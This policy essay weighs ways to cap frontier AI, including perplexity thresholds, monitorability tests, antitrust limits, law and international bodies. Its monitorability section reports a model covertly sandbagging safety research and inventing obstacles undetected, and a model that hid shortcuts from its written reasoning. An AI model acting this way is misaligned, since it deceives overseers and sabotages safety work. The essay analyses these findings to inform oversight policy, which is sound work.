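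Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from this training in prediction, and that most other techniques harness what is already there. If so, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities rather than its result on a particular exam. Developers can calculate it during training, so a company could stop a run at an agreed level. It also reflects improvements from better methods, which a limit on computing power does not. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus thinks it is much better than computing power alone for this reason, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

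### What perplexity misses

OpenAI's own figures contain the best evidence against relying on perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step and to work as agents, and nearly all of that progress came after pretraining. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would not have blocked any of it. Perplexity has since become more informative, because OpenAI's scores improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. But a company that reached a perplexity limit could still move its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable.

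Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Model A's developer had treated "is on" and "the stove" as one token each. The model would still give the whole phrase a probability of 1 in 64, but over two tokens instead of four. Its perplexity would rise from 2.83 to 8, and its log-perplexity would double to 2.08, although it would predict the phrase equally well. Developers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

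The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because it tested its models on its own private code. A model trained on a lot of similar code will also look better than one trained on novels. OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its graph may be an artefact of the measurement. A shared limit would need a secret test text that covers a mix of subjects, is held by somebody other than the companies, and is replaced whenever any of it leaks.

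A score also does not translate into a list of abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the race to build superintelligence, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Negotiators would therefore be choosing a score without knowing what a model with that score can do.

The number also would not measure how AI compares with people, and OpenAI wants to limit AI's capability relative to people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested both on next-token prediction in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), and people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI had already surpassed people at least four years before the dispute.

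Perplexity would work better as a warning than as a limit. If a company's new model scores much lower than its previous one on the same text, something has probably changed, and old safety tests may no longer be enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric both to track and to create limits around. Every company could start publishing its scores over time now, but nobody has yet established the link between perplexity and danger that limits would require.

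### Testing monitorability as the first threshold

OpenAI proposes that the first threshold depend on monitorability, or how well developers can tell what a model is doing. This is sensible, because people can't decide to stop something they haven't noticed. But two findings from the autumn show how a company could pass such a test without being able to monitor its model.

The first comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some kinds of safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's poorer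 work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. Instead, Astra did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

No reviewer could have found this by looking at one task, because Astra failed most items under both descriptions. The pattern appears only when the two descriptions are compared across many items. A tester would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16% at the usual standard of statistical significance, even if the items were all independent. A monitorability test that consists of reading transcripts would therefore miss this kind of behaviour.

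The finding is also a problem for OpenAI's wider proposal, which would raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grows, because AI models now do part of the research on those methods. If a model quietly does that work badly, the company may reject a good safeguard because the experiment failed. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, a stage that perplexity does not measure, so two models with the same perplexity could differ in the property the first threshold concerns.

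Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a mistake that made the model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behavior. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but among the shortcuts it took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone relying on the reasoning alone would have missed those shortcuts, and a company looking only at the 61% drop would have wrongly concluded that its model had become more honest.

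For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A monitorability threshold would put pressure on companies to penalise it, since a model whose reasoning looks clean is more likely to pass, and a company that needs to pass may train for that appearance without quite meaning to. The test should therefore use cases where the testers already know what the model did and count how many the monitor catches, rather than how much bad reasoning it finds. Companies should also have to disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, even by accident.

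Even with a good test of this kind, testers can count only the misbehaviour they know about. OpenAI found Astra's underperformance after staff noticed something odd, and has not found the exact cause.

### The handover dispute

A few days before OpenAI's statement, the argument over human control had become a dispute between companies. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that executives at rival companies were resisting a common view inside Anthropic. According to unnamed sources, the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics feared that this would gradually lead people to give up free will.

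Amodei denied it the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes handing over government to AI but distinguished this from automating particular tasks. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he thinks more AI agency is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, and that it could save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own.

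The evidence for the original charge is thin, because the sources were anonymous and Anthropic's rivals had something to gain. Altman had been warning against surrendering decisions to advanced systems since at least 4 November, as Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and judges Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The closest Mowshowitz came to finding a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation. But the denial covers only Amodei's own opinions, while Axios had reported on a view among the staff.

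The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear in principle but may not last in practice, particularly inside an AI company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next model. For example, a developer might have 50 engineers who can each review 20 code changes a day. While AI and people together write 1,000 changes a day, the engineers can read them all. When AI writes 10,000, they can read only one in ten, and the company has other AI systems read the rest. If those systems later also choose which tenth the engineers see, they control the review process, even though nobody decided to hand it over.

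Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, has warned about this kind of handover. According to Mowshowitz, it wants governments to quickly get a much better view of the handover through reports on how much of their AI development companies have automated. Companies could meet this request with figures they probably already have. A useful report from the developer described above would give the share of changes that a person had read, and how often AI reviewers had approved something that a person would have rejected.

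Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks people can and should keep control by using AI to watch AI. He envisions aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones, with people using that lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. This is the most developed alternative to handover in the dispute, and it deals with the finance ministry's problem by supplying the peers that a superintelligence would otherwise lack. Its weakness is that the monitors may share the faults of the systems they watch, and a second monitor adds little if it misses the same things as the first. OpenAI's monitors missed most of what Astra did. Barak expects people to lose control quickly if they stay on the present path.

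Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that AI companies know people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer, and that the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. Barak's approach, for example, would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz considers only one alternative less doomed than handover, which is not building superintelligence. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, rejects the idea that the industry silently agrees on handover. But an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says that organisations that rely more on AI tend to beat those that don't, whatever their original goals, so handover might happen anyway.

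Mowshowitz is right that no company has published a procedure for people to check the decisions of a system far smarter than they are. A company without such a procedure can still avoid disaster by stopping before it builds such a system. OpenAI's thresholds would in effect require this, if somebody could enforce them.

### The antitrust obstacle

The quickest route would be an agreement among the leading companies, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to restrict output especially harshly. A joint promise not to build models above a certain capability level looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Anyone who proves an injury from an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses.

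Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which American engineers refused to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The court refused to hear arguments that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

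Chatbot subscribers have already sued over a slowdown, claiming that company leaders' public support for it amounts to an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). They may find that hard to prove, because companies are free to slow down separately and several executives holding the same opinion is not in itself a conspiracy. A signed agreement setting a numerical limit would be far better evidence.

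Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because they fit different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share test methods, incident reports and monitoring research without much legal risk, since none of that stops them competing. A cap on capability may need a waiver because it restricts what customers pay for.

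There is good reason for antitrust scrutiny, because a limit that holds everyone at today's level also protects whoever is ahead today. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about the government's intentions, but only Congress can reliably stop private customers from suing.

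### A federal law

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies may lawfully campaign together for a law and then obey it. Hours before OpenAI published its statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Recursive self-improvement means AI repeatedly building better AI with little human involvement.

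Anthropic has itself adopted a speed limit and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. To check a waiting period, an inspector needs only two dates and the records of what the model was used for, which is much easier than measuring intelligence. But a 14-day wait on its own would permit 26 rounds of improvement a year, so it helps only if people use each wait to test the model and can refuse to go on.

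An American law would bind American companies, and people disagree about whether that is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely.

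Much of this disagreement is about how long researchers need to learn how to control the next models. If they need six more months and the lead is nine months, a domestic slowdown can give them enough time, but it can't if they need ten years. Britain's AI Security Institute has given ministers little reason to assume the shorter time. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would make more capable systems safe.

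### An atomic energy agency for AI

In July 2026 Altman proposed an American-led international forum to set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies access to AI if they follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the examples he drew on included aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The offer of access is a real incentive to follow the rules, much as the promise of civilian nuclear technology was.

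The IAEA's inspections follow a principle similar to the stopping-time condition. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon would take about that long. Inspectors can do this because plutonium is rare, measurable and hard to make. An AI inspector could count chips and read the logs of large training runs, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy out of the building in minutes.

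The politics would also be harder for an AI agency. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, since they have most of the frontier developers. The IAEA also does not punish violations itself, but reports them to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear powers have vetoes. It reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

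Few countries have built nuclear weapons since inspections began, and the inspectors deserve some of the credit, so that record isn't a reason to give up on the idea. It does suggest that an agency could give governments warning and evidence but could not make a great power stop.

### Britain's G20 proposal and a ban

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

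One advantage of the G20 is that both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and its agreements aren't binding, so it could face the same problems as the weapons talks in Geneva. The first guardrail also calls for something that the AI Security Institute says nobody knows how to ensure. Reporting incidents and admitting independent experts are more promising, because governments can tell whether they are happening. The institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and those details will show whether anything in the compact can be measured.

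Others want governments to forbid superintelligence altogether, including Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the campaign group ControlAI. A statement that Aguirre's institute organised in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for a prohibition because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction.

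One clear advantage of a ban over OpenAI's rising thresholds is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build, who must persuade a great many people before starting. Under a threshold system, a regulator facing an impatient company must decide at each threshold whether the safeguards are good enough, and the Davis-Besse case shows how an extension that looks small can win approval.

But a ban needs a measurable threshold as much as a limit does, because developers won't declare that their own models are forbidden. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposed capping the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations. Computation is easier to verify than perplexity, but the cap would have to fall as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as one that had previously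 needed nine times as much computation. A ban would also need the same inspectors as an international agency, and Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would apply to it if those inspectors were denied access.

| Route | Who could act against a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between companies | The other companies, if it is a contract | Antitrust law, and rivals that don't sign |
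| Federal law | American regulators and courts | Doesn't bind developers in other countries |
| International agency | Member governments | The United States and China would have to admit inspectors |
| G20 compact | Nobody directly | Members can ignore it |
| Ban on superintelligence | National authorities, with inspectors abroad | Needs a measurable line and wide agreement |

These routes are compatible, but the order matters. A federal law could require companies to keep training records and admit evaluators, both of which an international agency would need. It would also let American negotiators offer China commitments they could keep.

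### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that capability should be at the centre of the debate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

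On this view, the finance ministry has more say in its future than OpenAI's argument implies. No model can make it adopt a plan with 40,000 provisions. The ministry could refuse any plan its staff can't explain, try new policies in one region first, and keep enough trained people to run the tax system without AI. These steps don't require agreement on a measure of intelligence, and a country can begin alone.

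Resilience is weaker against an attack, because the victim can't choose how fast to adopt the attacker's AI. AI is also improving fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and hacking is one of them, since an agent gets immediate feedback on whether it got in. Hugging Face had competent defenders and still lost control of several clusters in under 13 hours. Better defences could have lengthened that time, though, and more time before serious harm helps even if stopping the AI takes just as long.
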